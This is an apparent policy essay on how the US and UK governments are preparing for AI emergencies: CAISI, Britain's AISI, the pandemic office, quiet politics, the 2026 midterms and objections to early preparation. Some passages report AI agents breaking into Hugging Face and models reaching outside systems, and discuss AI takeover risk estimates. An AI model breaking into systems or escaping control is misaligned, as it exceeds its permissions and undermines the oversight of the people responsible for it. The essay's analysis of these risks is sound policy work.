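| AI developers report training plans, safety tests and large computing clusters | Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 | Stopped with the repeal |
| Cloud companies report foreigners who train large models | Commerce had proposed a rule in January 2024 | Frozen for review |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | In force | New version in April 2025, with most of the substance kept |
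| National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and data | Pilot running | A House committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to put it into law |

The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the repeal itself changed little, because agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks. That is a fair description of the finished reports and guidelines, which stayed available unless an agency chose to replace them, but less so of the developers' duty to hand over safety results, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed among the requirements that ended immediately. Those results were probably the most useful part of the order in an emergency. A new president can freeze a proposed rule in a day but usually needs a formal process to remove a final one, so an agency that wants a rule to last has to finish it well before an election.

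Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement order. In it, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025).

The review left most of the rules on the government's own use of AI in place. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that agencies still had to name a chief AI officer, keep a governance board and test high-impact systems. They also now had to disclose publicly when they exempted a system from the safeguards. Trump had signed similar principles in 2020, so he was partly keeping his own policy. But using AI well does little to prepare a government for an AI emergency.

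### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute survived because Biden's order had not created it. The Commerce Department announced the institute a day after Biden signed the order, but had set it up inside NIST under older powers. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, writing that its future was bright (Insurance Journal, 2025). Later that month, Axios learned that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires, expected to lose their jobs. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of about 3,400 staff and called the institute "effectively done for". Instead, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June.

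Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission had continued under a new name because both parties supported it. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in focus from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

The duties listed in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) give some support to both. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of rival countries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and oppose foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. The list doesn't mention loss of control, but it allows for other "demonstrable risks".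 By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed support for AI adoption as the centre's first priority in a presentation. The second renaming, in the autumn, changed less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's leadership was least stable more than a year after the change of president. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November NIST's director was still running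 the centre as well. In May the department had also taken down a web page about the centre's newest testing agreements, and in June the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

The technical work lasted better than the leadership. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety under Biden, was still in the post in July 2026, and Transformer reported that testing had continued throughout. But the government had not kept a settled way to use its experts, and few people had to take their results into account. The centre seems to have done tests only days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but presidential advisers and business leaders had far more influence on the decision.

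### Britain's institute

Britain's AISI has worked under three prime ministers. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it in 2023, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and continued to study loss of control. It has received more money under Andy Burnham.

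Both countries dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, with quite different results. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and a much larger budget. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

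No statute protects AISI. Labour ministers talked in 2024 of making it independent by law, but it remains part of the government. It has probably survived more because each new set of ministers found it useful. It has also had an easier test than its American counterpart, because no prime minister has yet come to power promising to undo the previous one's AI policy, whereas Trump's party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order. The decision to place AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet makes ministers more likely to listen to it for now, but would also make it easier for a hostile prime minister to reshape.

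### A law without a staff

Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) by statute, which gave it legal protection that both AI institutes lack. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law in December 2022, made the office the president's principal adviser on pandemics and required it to clarify agencies' roles and support drills. It opened in mid-2023 with Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, as its first director (AABB, 2023). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* recommended the office as a model for AI emergencies.

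The White House pandemic preparedness office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024. By mid-2025 it had none, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Biden's staff had left, and Gerald Parker, the new administration's choice to lead the office, had resigned. A former White House official told KVIA, a Texas broadcaster, that the office existed "in name only". It stayed empty for about a year. In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to run the office, but she had no staff of her own.

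The White House says three of its policy councils share the work. The councils also have the previous administration's outbreak playbook, which went to the National Security Council when the office emptied. A former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably taken the playbook out again, but the official did not know how the administration was following it. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) has requested records to find out which plans are in force.

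The lack of staff also seems to have slowed Trump's own policies. In 2025 he restricted research that can make viruses more dangerous and gave the White House science office at most 180 days to issue new guidelines. A year later the guidelines were still unfinished, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) lost all its staff even though Congress had required it by law, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) kept a working team without such a requirement. The comparison is imperfect because pandemic policy was far more divisive after COVID-19 than AI testing was. A law can create an office, but the president still chooses whom to appoint, and outsiders can rarely get a court to order an appointment. Trump had disbanded a similar unit with no statute in 2018, and Biden rebuilt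 it in 2021 on his own authority. OPPR's statute preserved its title and list of duties, which may have made it slightly easier to reopen.

### What makes capacity last

Where people work may explain much of this difference. White House staff often leave with the president who brought them in, while most of NIST's scientists are career employees who expect to serve several presidents. Career posts protect a new team less, because recent hires can still be on probation, so a president who wants a testing team to last should hire it early in the term. The plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House creates a different risk, which is that they may leave with the president. According to Reuters, a White House official explained the move by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is a fair reason to bring them closer. They could go to the White House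 on loan and keep their permanent posts at NIST.

Signed agreements with companies survived the change of president surprisingly well. The compulsory reporting in Biden's order ended, while the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024 continued under new terms. Ball and Frazier point out that the leading companies were still giving CAISI their models in 2026. A president could cancel the reporting duty without anyone else's consent, but the agreements suited both the companies and the new administration. They will last only as long as they suit both sides, and a government can't rely on them for results that a company would rather hide.

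Multi-year funding protects staff less than it appears to. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a government technology loan spread over two years. The loan makes planning easier but doesn't prevent staff from being dismissed. Congress had given NIST's chip industry programme several years of funding, yet in February 2025 most of its employees expected to lose their jobs. Multi-year funding is better at protecting things a government has already contracted for, such as computing time or outside experts on call.

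Support from both parties helped CAISI. Before Trump returned to office, more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had asked Congress to establish the institute in law. But OPPR's law also came from a Democrat and a Republican, so early bipartisan support is not enough. CAISI's advantage may be that powerful companies still want it to exist, though their support could weaken once its findings delay profitable releases.

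A statute would still help CAISI, mainly if it contained duties that outsiders could check. A law requiring the centre to publish its assessments within a set time would have made the silence since June harder to impose. The bill the House science committee approved unanimously would at least stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre by memo.

Forethought suggests building private or foreign alternatives to some of the federal government's functions in case it loses most of its ability to act. Britain's AISI already provides such an alternative to some extent when it finds faults in American models. Although an ally's testers can warn a company, they can't order an American agency to respond.

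### The cost of permanence

Making capacity hard to abolish also makes its mistakes hard to correct. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy survived two changes of prime minister, but ministers had to abandon it when COVID-19 arrived. Biden's order had faults too. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* argued that it did not make clear which agency, if any, was responsible for systems that escape human control, or what the government should do after a worrying test result. If Congress had copied the order into law in 2023, officials might still have had to work around both gaps in July 2026.

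Elected leaders also have a right to change course, but this is a stronger argument against entrenching rules for companies than against protecting a team that measures what models can do. Trump opposed Biden's approach, yet by June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, he wanted early access to models, and the testers he had inherited were available to help.

Congress could therefore protect the testing team and its duty to report while letting officials revise the list of dangers it looks for. The House Science Committee's draft bill (2026) goes some way towards this by letting the commerce secretary study whether the centre should move within the department or have more powers. But the bill would authorise only $20 million a year until 2032, and Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient. Obernolte proposed $100 million and no limit on the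 number of technical experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures.

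## Can officials prepare without making AI a campaign issue?

Officials can do most of this preparation without voters paying much attention, and so far they mostly have. People who want governments to prepare disagree about whether to keep it that way. Some think public attention would ruin measures that need careful drafting. Others think companies will block anything costly unless voters are watching.

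### Secret, little noticed or bipartisan

"Quiet" preparation can mean that a government keeps the work secret, that it publishes work few people read, or that both parties support the work and neither gains by campaigning against it. These examples from 2026 show that preparation can be quiet in one sense but not in another.

| Example | Published? | Much public attention? | Support across parties? |
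|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework for testing models | Not by September | Little | Groups on the left and right asked for its release |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | Yes | Little | Unanimous in committee |
| Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030* | Yes | Little | Never put to a vote |
| Opposition to local data centres | Yes | A great deal | Most voters in both parties |

Officials who want to avoid a political fight have good reason to seek support in both parties, and may have reason to avoid publicity. But they should keep a document secret only if publishing it would help an attacker or expose a source, not to avoid a fight. Secrecy can also attract attention. The White House framework made news partly because outsiders couldn't read it.

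### Force and precision

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues for keeping detailed AI policy out of campaigns. He thinks that once voters care a great deal about some aspect of AI, policy on it will follow the national mood more than the merits of any proposal. Strong public interest gives a measure political force, but its supporters lose control of the details. Many advocates instead assume that as AI becomes a bigger issue, politicians will take more interest and then do roughly what the public wants.

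One reason is that people find it hard to see what AI is doing. Benefits such as faster growth or new medicines arrive slowly and indirectly, so few voters will credit AI for them. Layoffs are easier to notice. The risks that worry Leicht most, such as AI-assisted attacks and models that act unpredictably, may give little warning. Many of AI's harshest critics also think it is a scam, so they see no reason to prepare for powerful systems. Voters could therefore become very worried about AI and still misunderstand the danger.

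Politicians then attach AI to causes they already have. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career opposing corporate power, came to support a pause in AI development. Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of the big technology companies, became a critic of AI labs too. Leicht expects the success of such campaigns to depend on how well AI fits the existing cause and how unhappy people are with the economy, neither of which anyone working on AI policy controls.

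Leicht thinks some measures, including safety rules for frontier models and international treaties, could be worse than nothing if they are only roughly right. A heavy-handed law might lead companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them, or lock in technical details that soon become obsolete. He wants officials, companies and advocates to settle these measures early, while each side can still compromise without a public fight.

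Other measures, such as large-scale redistribution if AI destroys many jobs, will never pass without mass support. Leicht advises drafting proposals for these before the public demands them and showing them to the politicians likely to take up the issue. For example, left-wing politicians may soon call for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Opponents of this tax could start explaining now why a general rise in corporate income tax would be as popular and work better. Companies could prepare an offer of generous but temporary welfare payments for displaced workers. Such work requires few resources before an issue becomes prominent, and it fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

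Public anger is much more useful for stopping a policy than for designing one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht notes that opponents of such moratoria ranged from artists in Nashville to people on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme who fear that AI will end humanity. They needed only a shared dislike of the proposal to oppose it, but they agree on much less now that Congress has to decide what to do instead.

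### Leicht's answer on consent

Leicht admits that delaying the public's say on AI troubles him, but he argues that people in a republic elect representatives to work on problems and then judge them on the results. He would give officials until at least the 2028 presidential election to produce something, with little public pressure in the meantime. He doesn't think this would exclude voters, because he expects AI to become a major issue whatever anyone does.

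Most government works this way, and few voters expect to be consulted about an emergency exercise. But voters can only judge a record they can see. Leicht's answer therefore justifies public work that gets little notice, but not a secret testing framework or a private request to stop research. It also depends on voters being able to judge that record before it is too late to change course. A new government can reorganise a testing team in a month, but it might be unable to reverse the effects of several years of unrestricted automated AI research.

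### What business gains from silence

In a 2011 book, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Morgan and Ibsen (2021) explain why in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. When few voters follow a technical question, politicians have little reason to learn about it and officials need information that companies have, so companies get a large part in writing the rules. When voters start to care, companies have to compete with many other groups, and politicians worry about seeming to favour business. For instance, the pay of Swissair's managers caused a public outcry in Switzerland after the airline collapsed in 2001. Business opposed the resulting proposal on executive pay, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

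AI policy looks like a good example of what Culpepper calls quiet politics. Governments depend on a few companies for access to models and for warnings about them. Hillier (2026) reports in *Capitol Hill Climbing* that eight of the largest technology firms spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and that Meta had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress in 2024. Those lobbyists work on many subjects besides AI. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and only one was with academics. If voters aren't watching, the people at those meetings will help settle the details that Leicht wants to get right.

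Culpepper has since studied what makes the public pay attention. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed him and Taeku Lee of Harvard about surveys of nearly 70,000 people. In their experiments, people who read a real news story about a corporate scandal became more supportive of regulating companies than people who hadn't. Lee had expected stories that focused on individual victims to have a stronger effect, but they mostly didn't.

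The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 crisis, shows how a scandal can change a vote. In 2010 Senate Republicans were blocking the bill. Senator Carl Levin's investigators went through about two million Goldman Sachs emails and found staff disparaging investments the bank was selling to its clients. Levin questioned the bank's executives about the emails at a public hearing. Republicans still disliked the bill, but within days they stopped blocking it because they did not want to be seen defending Goldman Sachs. Congress loosened the law in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which the change had freed from some of the law's requirements, failed in 2023. Culpepper accepts that companies usually win back some ground once the public loses interest.

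Public attention doesn't always hurt business. German banks campaigned openly against EU capital rules and got them loosened by persuading other companies and trade unions that small firms would find it harder to borrow. Governments can also make deals on one issue while voters are vocal about another. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government taxed foreign banks heavily while continuing to cooperate with German carmakers. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes the style of populist parties as "high-volume, low-content noisy politics", which is close to Leicht's complaint.

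Brexit is the best evidence in this research for Leicht's argument. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Some ministers and business groups argued that the withdrawal treaty needed detailed technical work away from constant publicity, but they could not draw public attention away from the issue.

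Companies also have most influence over quiet policy when they are united, and AI companies are divided. Some fund campaigns against regulation and others fund campaigns for it. Culpepper points out that once Britain's big banks knew new rules were coming after the financial crisis, each fought for its own interests, which gave the government more freedom to act. A government could exploit a similar split over AI without a public campaign, for instance by offering every developer the testing terms that the most cooperative one has already accepted.

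### Is political will the missing ingredient?

Some advocates of stricter safety rules believe that governments lack the will to act more than they lack ideas. They point to DNA screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA check that customers aren't ordering parts of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended it for years and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but by mid-2026 it was still not required. AI companies have also left known safety measures unused. In one rating, the best company scored 35% for its safety practices. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry could score an estimated 59%.

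Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how more political will could affect the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45% if the world makes roughly its present effort, and about 19% under a strong international agreement. He had earlier put the risk under an agreement at 7%, which shows how rough these figures are, but in both versions he expects an agreement to reduce the risk a great deal.

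Advocates see some progress in Congress. By mid-2026, 40 of its 535 members had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023. The advocates say the number has been doubling about every five and a half months. But if a handful means five, the number doubled only three times in more than three years, or about once every 13 months, so the faster rate can apply to only part of that period. Mentioning the subject also takes little commitment, and far fewer members have introduced bills on it. Those who have include Hawley, Sanders and Senator Richard Blumenthal.

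Building political will doesn't have to make AI a campaign issue. These advocates mostly want to hold repeated meetings with between 100 and 1,000 people who make or shape decisions, and they think election advertising rarely reaches those people. In Canada, an organiser from the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of Parliament from several parties to sign a public statement about the risks of superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. Leicht would have little reason to object to that method, though he might object to what the members went on to propose. The two sides conflict mainly when private persuasion fails and advocates turn to voters.

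### The 2028 primaries

Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, wants advocates to deliberately appeal to voters about AI. Both parties will have open presidential primaries in 2028. Herd expects every serious candidate to sound cautious about AI by the general election because the public already dislikes it, so voters who want a president who is sincerely concerned will have to choose one in the primaries. That leaves advocates until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates. According to Herd, some of the most careful forecasts put much of the chance of decisive AI developments in the 2029–2033 presidential term.

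The choice of president matters, as the emptying of the federal pandemic office showed. Herd's claim that AI could decide a nomination is weaker. One commenter replied that many people disliked AI but few would vote on it. In the polling the commenter cited, a third of voters named an economic issue as their most important and 7% named immigration, while too few named AI for it to appear in the results.

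Herd conceded that the argument depended on AI becoming more prominent, but pointed out that, with opinion so divided, AI would not need many more voters to catch up with immigration. Herd also compared the present with January 2020, just before COVID-19 changed nearly everyone's priorities within weeks. A similar change is possible, but it would take a shock of that size, and no one can count on one happening in time for the primaries.

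Another commenter reviewed the likely candidates and found that those with the strongest policies don't always share the concern behind them. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposes halting data-centre construction until Congress passes a long list of other laws, yet she calls AI a bubble. Vice President JD Vance expects AI to be very important but has tended to dismiss worries about safety. A voter worried mainly about an escaped model would have trouble choosing between them. Leicht considers the data-centre bill, which Sanders also backs, a prime example of what happens when an issue gains political force before anyone has worked out the details.

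### What voters want and what they vote on

Support for AI regulation is broad. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation. Respondents also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. Among Democrats, 88% supported an off switch for the most powerful systems, as did 83% of Republicans. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adults, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

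The wording probably raised the largest of these figures. In the institute's question, one option was standards that would prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and the other left all responsibility to users. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, a majority always supported it, but support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

The poll also shows how much opinion depends on the choices people are given. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% supported a ban, but support fell to 38% when the alternative included safeguards. That fits Leicht's advice to have a well-designed option ready before an issue becomes prominent, because some people who seem to want a ban would accept something milder.

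Few voters rank AI among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, only about 2% did both. Most of those who prioritized AI must have had some other reason, such as jobs.

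Voters who don't choose candidates based on AI may still care about it. People can think a disaster is likely and still vote on rent or medical bills, especially if they expect the disaster to be far off or see no candidate who could prevent it. Politicians will treat AI as a minor issue whether or not these voters care. But minor issues can grow, and Gizmodo reported a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

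### AI in the 2026 midterms

Much of the AI money in the midterms went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they disclose their donors and don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been another large donor. Its rival, Public First, campaigns for stricter rules, and Anthropic is a major backer.

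Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. Leading the Future could say it had punished the author of an AI law, but the leading candidates agreed that AI needed safeguards, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

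Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive November race also failed. In South Carolina, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million by Stan's count, and slightly less by others, backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) had already found AI super PACs changing tactics in October because of a backlash in both parties. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

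These defeats are easy to overinterpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning and found that the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money had lost nine. But cryptocurrency groups supplied most of that money, including more than $64 million in Ohio alone. Public First supported some of the losing candidates, but in Colorado it spent $600,000 against a sitting Republican, who lost. White also notes that such groups often back near-certain winners in safe seats, so a high success rate would also prove little.

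Democrats won control of Congress, and voters had many reasons for choosing them. In July, 42% of registered voters told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they saw their vote as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported at the end of October that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. NBC's exit polls also found that voters were most concerned about economic issues (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*).

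Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. In the exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important issue. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

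The elections therefore made data centres an ordinary political issue but mostly left out other aspects of AI. People can see a data centre, and many worry about how it will affect their area. The questions officials have to settle before an emergency, such as who tests a model or who leads the response if one escapes, don't seem to have decided any race. This could change if a candidate links those questions to data centres, since voters may already have strong views on data centres when a government seeks the power to shut them down.

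### Will companies compromise without pressure?

Leicht expects companies to compromise because, he argues, resisting every rule would force moderate advocates to join with populists, and the industry would end up with much harsher laws. He also thinks the two sides are more evenly matched than they were in the fights over tobacco, because advocates of regulation now have money, expertise and access in Washington.

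Companies have made some concessions with little pressure from voters, including their testing agreements with CAISI, but these were easy to make. Measures that might delay a product have met more resistance. The White House accord, which involves larger concessions, came only after several companies had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems.

Public pressure has a mixed record too. In their May letter, Bannon and other Trump supporters called for compulsory testing. David Sacks objected to an earlier version of the order, and the one Trump signed in June made testing voluntary. The letter may have helped to save the order by showing that some of the president's own supporters wanted action. But on whether testing should be compulsory, a well-connected adviser who shared industry's concerns had more influence than a public letter from allies, as Culpepper's theory predicts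 for an issue that few people vote on.

One difficulty with Leicht's plan is that companies have reason to compromise quietly only while they believe a public backlash is coming. If everyone kept AI out of campaigns, the threat would fade and so would the reason to give anything up. The midterms have made the threat more believable, so the next year or so may be a better time than most for a quiet agreement.

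### Can anyone delay salience?

Leicht thinks the AI policy world can keep an issue quiet for some time, because the public often pays attention to what politicians talk about, and campaign donors can persuade politicians to talk about something else. That would require the rival networks to coordinate. In 2026 they instead spent heavily against each other and made Bores's primary a national story. The midterms show that Leicht's approach would be hard to start, but not that it fails, since nobody has really tried it.

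Events may also end the delay. The Hugging Face break-in did not make loss of control a major voting issue, but a break-in that closed hospitals or emptied bank accounts might. An official who has been promised two quiet years should prepare to lose them at short notice by finishing a usable first draft of the most important measures within months and improving it later.

Leicht accepts that someone who expects catastrophe by default may prefer any progress, however imprecise, to delay. Someone who thinks most bad AI laws would be hard to repeal will prefer to wait for a better law. More polling won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about how great the danger is.

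### What needs voters' consent?

How much public consent a measure needs should depend on whom it binds and how easily a later government could undo it. Officials can reasonably plan exercises, hire testers and choose a lead agency under the authority voters have already given them. A permanent duty on companies needs a vote in the legislature, even if few people follow the debate.

Some measures would place a heavy burden on the public, such as emergency powers to cut off services that millions of people use, or large changes to taxes or welfare. Governments need to publish the outline of these measures in advance. If a government hides its plan to shut down data centres until the day it uses it, people may not cooperate, and they would have good reason to feel deceived. Publishing the outline early would cause some arguments, but officials would still have time to change the plan in response.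 The government could keep technical details secret and let a committee of legislators from both parties read them.

### What has gone ahead quietly

Several kinds of preparation went ahead in 2026 without becoming prominent campaign issues. CAISI and Britain's AISI tested models under voluntary agreements. British officials published their AI scenarios and checked the state's response capabilities. Federal agencies received orders to strengthen their own networks and hire cybersecurity staff. Only the access period in Trump's order caused a serious dispute. In Congress, the bills on CAISI and on computing power for academics passed committee with no votes against.

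These steps either bind only the government or suit the companies involved. Congress has not made incident reporting compulsory or created a legal power to stop a dangerous model, and CAISI still has a very small budget. Low public attention seems to help officials build modest capacity, but it hasn't yet produced the precise, binding rules for frontier models that Leicht hopes for.

It also leaves that capacity with few defenders. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, the decision did the administration no obvious harm with voters, because hardly any of them had heard of the centre. Officials can reduce this risk without a campaign by giving other people a reason to notice if the work stops. Hospitals and power companies that receive regular warnings from a testing centre would complain if the warnings ended, and so would the legislators who represent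 them.

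## What are the main objections to preparing early?

Critics object to early preparation for conflicting reasons. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, fears it will lead to government licences for AI models. The campaign group ControlAI fears governments will settle for testing the most dangerous systems instead of banning them. Others expect that officials will plan for the wrong emergency, that AI companies will write the plans, or that a future leader will abuse them.

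### Planning for the wrong emergency

Nobody knows what the first serious AI emergency will look like, so most plans written now will probably go unused. Britain was admired for its pandemic preparations, but its strategy focused on influenza, and the pandemic that arrived in 2020 was a coronavirus. Picking the right AI threat is likely to be harder, because governments know far less about AI models escaping human control than about pandemics.

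Acting on a forecast can also do harm. In early 1976, US health officials found a new strain of swine flu among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, after being vaccinated. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it. Albert Sabin, who developed the oral polio vaccine, had come to favour storing the doses until the virus reappeared, which would still have wasted money but made nobody ill. Governments preparing for AI face a similar choice between keeping a drastic measure ready and using it because of a forecast.

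OpenAI's safety rules are a more recent test of whether anyone can plan for the right danger. Under them, the company should halt development if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, reports that in August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that level in a forthcoming model. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. So the rules had identified a real danger, and the company took at least some of the action they called for. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for these assessments, which the company denied.

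The best reply to this objection is that some preparations transfer well from one emergency to another. Britain moved its Brexit planners to pandemic work far more easily than it could rewrite its influenza strategy. Methods for planning under deep uncertainty favour this kind of flexible capacity, but some waste remains because some threats need specialised tools. Unused plans are not necessarily wasted, just as fire insurance is not wasted when there is no fire, but a department should still be able to say what they cost.

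### From voluntary checks to licences

Sacks raised the licensing objection in May, when he helped persuade Trump not to sign the first version of his AI order. He also feared that a later administration could easily make voluntary testing compulsory, according to a Politico report cited by Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. He thinks the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

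On those figures, a 90-day review would last a third to a half as long as the American lead, and a 30-day review a ninth to a sixth as long. However, a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the current one, so a delay in release would probably hurt its sales more than its research. Sacks seems to have found the 30-day review acceptable. He called it a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). He also made sure that taking part stayed voluntary, although others in the discussions wanted to make it compulsory, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports.

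There is good evidence that voluntary checks can become compulsory. Before Trump signed any order, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which Kahn describes as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new medicines, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. The order that Trump signed in June rules out using its framework to create a licence. But as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out, it also provides for a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which is what a compulsory system would need most. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system.

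A future president who wanted compulsory checks might find plenty of support. In a May poll of Republican voters, 79% favoured government testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns on the dangers of AI, so the wording of the questions may have raised these figures. Even so, majorities that large in Sacks's own party suggest that his fear is realistic.

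Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary scheme could become a template for a compulsory one, but they still think it worth having because a government with no settled process will make worse rules in a panic after an attack. They add that large companies may hesitate to adopt models whose risks nobody has checked, which could slow the use of AI. That point should matter to Sacks, who wants American AI to spread quickly.

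The treatment of Mythos partly supports this reply. While the White House was restricting Anthropic, it did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that this forced Anthropic to disable them. The controls were harsher for Anthropic than the 90-day voluntary review Sacks had opposed. But they came after Trump had signed the order, so having a voluntary process on paper did not prevent improvisation. The process might have done more if it had been running, but officials did not finish the framework until August.

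Both sides worry about panic, but they disagree about what causes it. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He thinks the fear is already excessive and that new institutions would give it more power. Frazier and Rozenshtein expect the worst panic to follow a real attack, and they want an institution already in place to keep the response proportionate.

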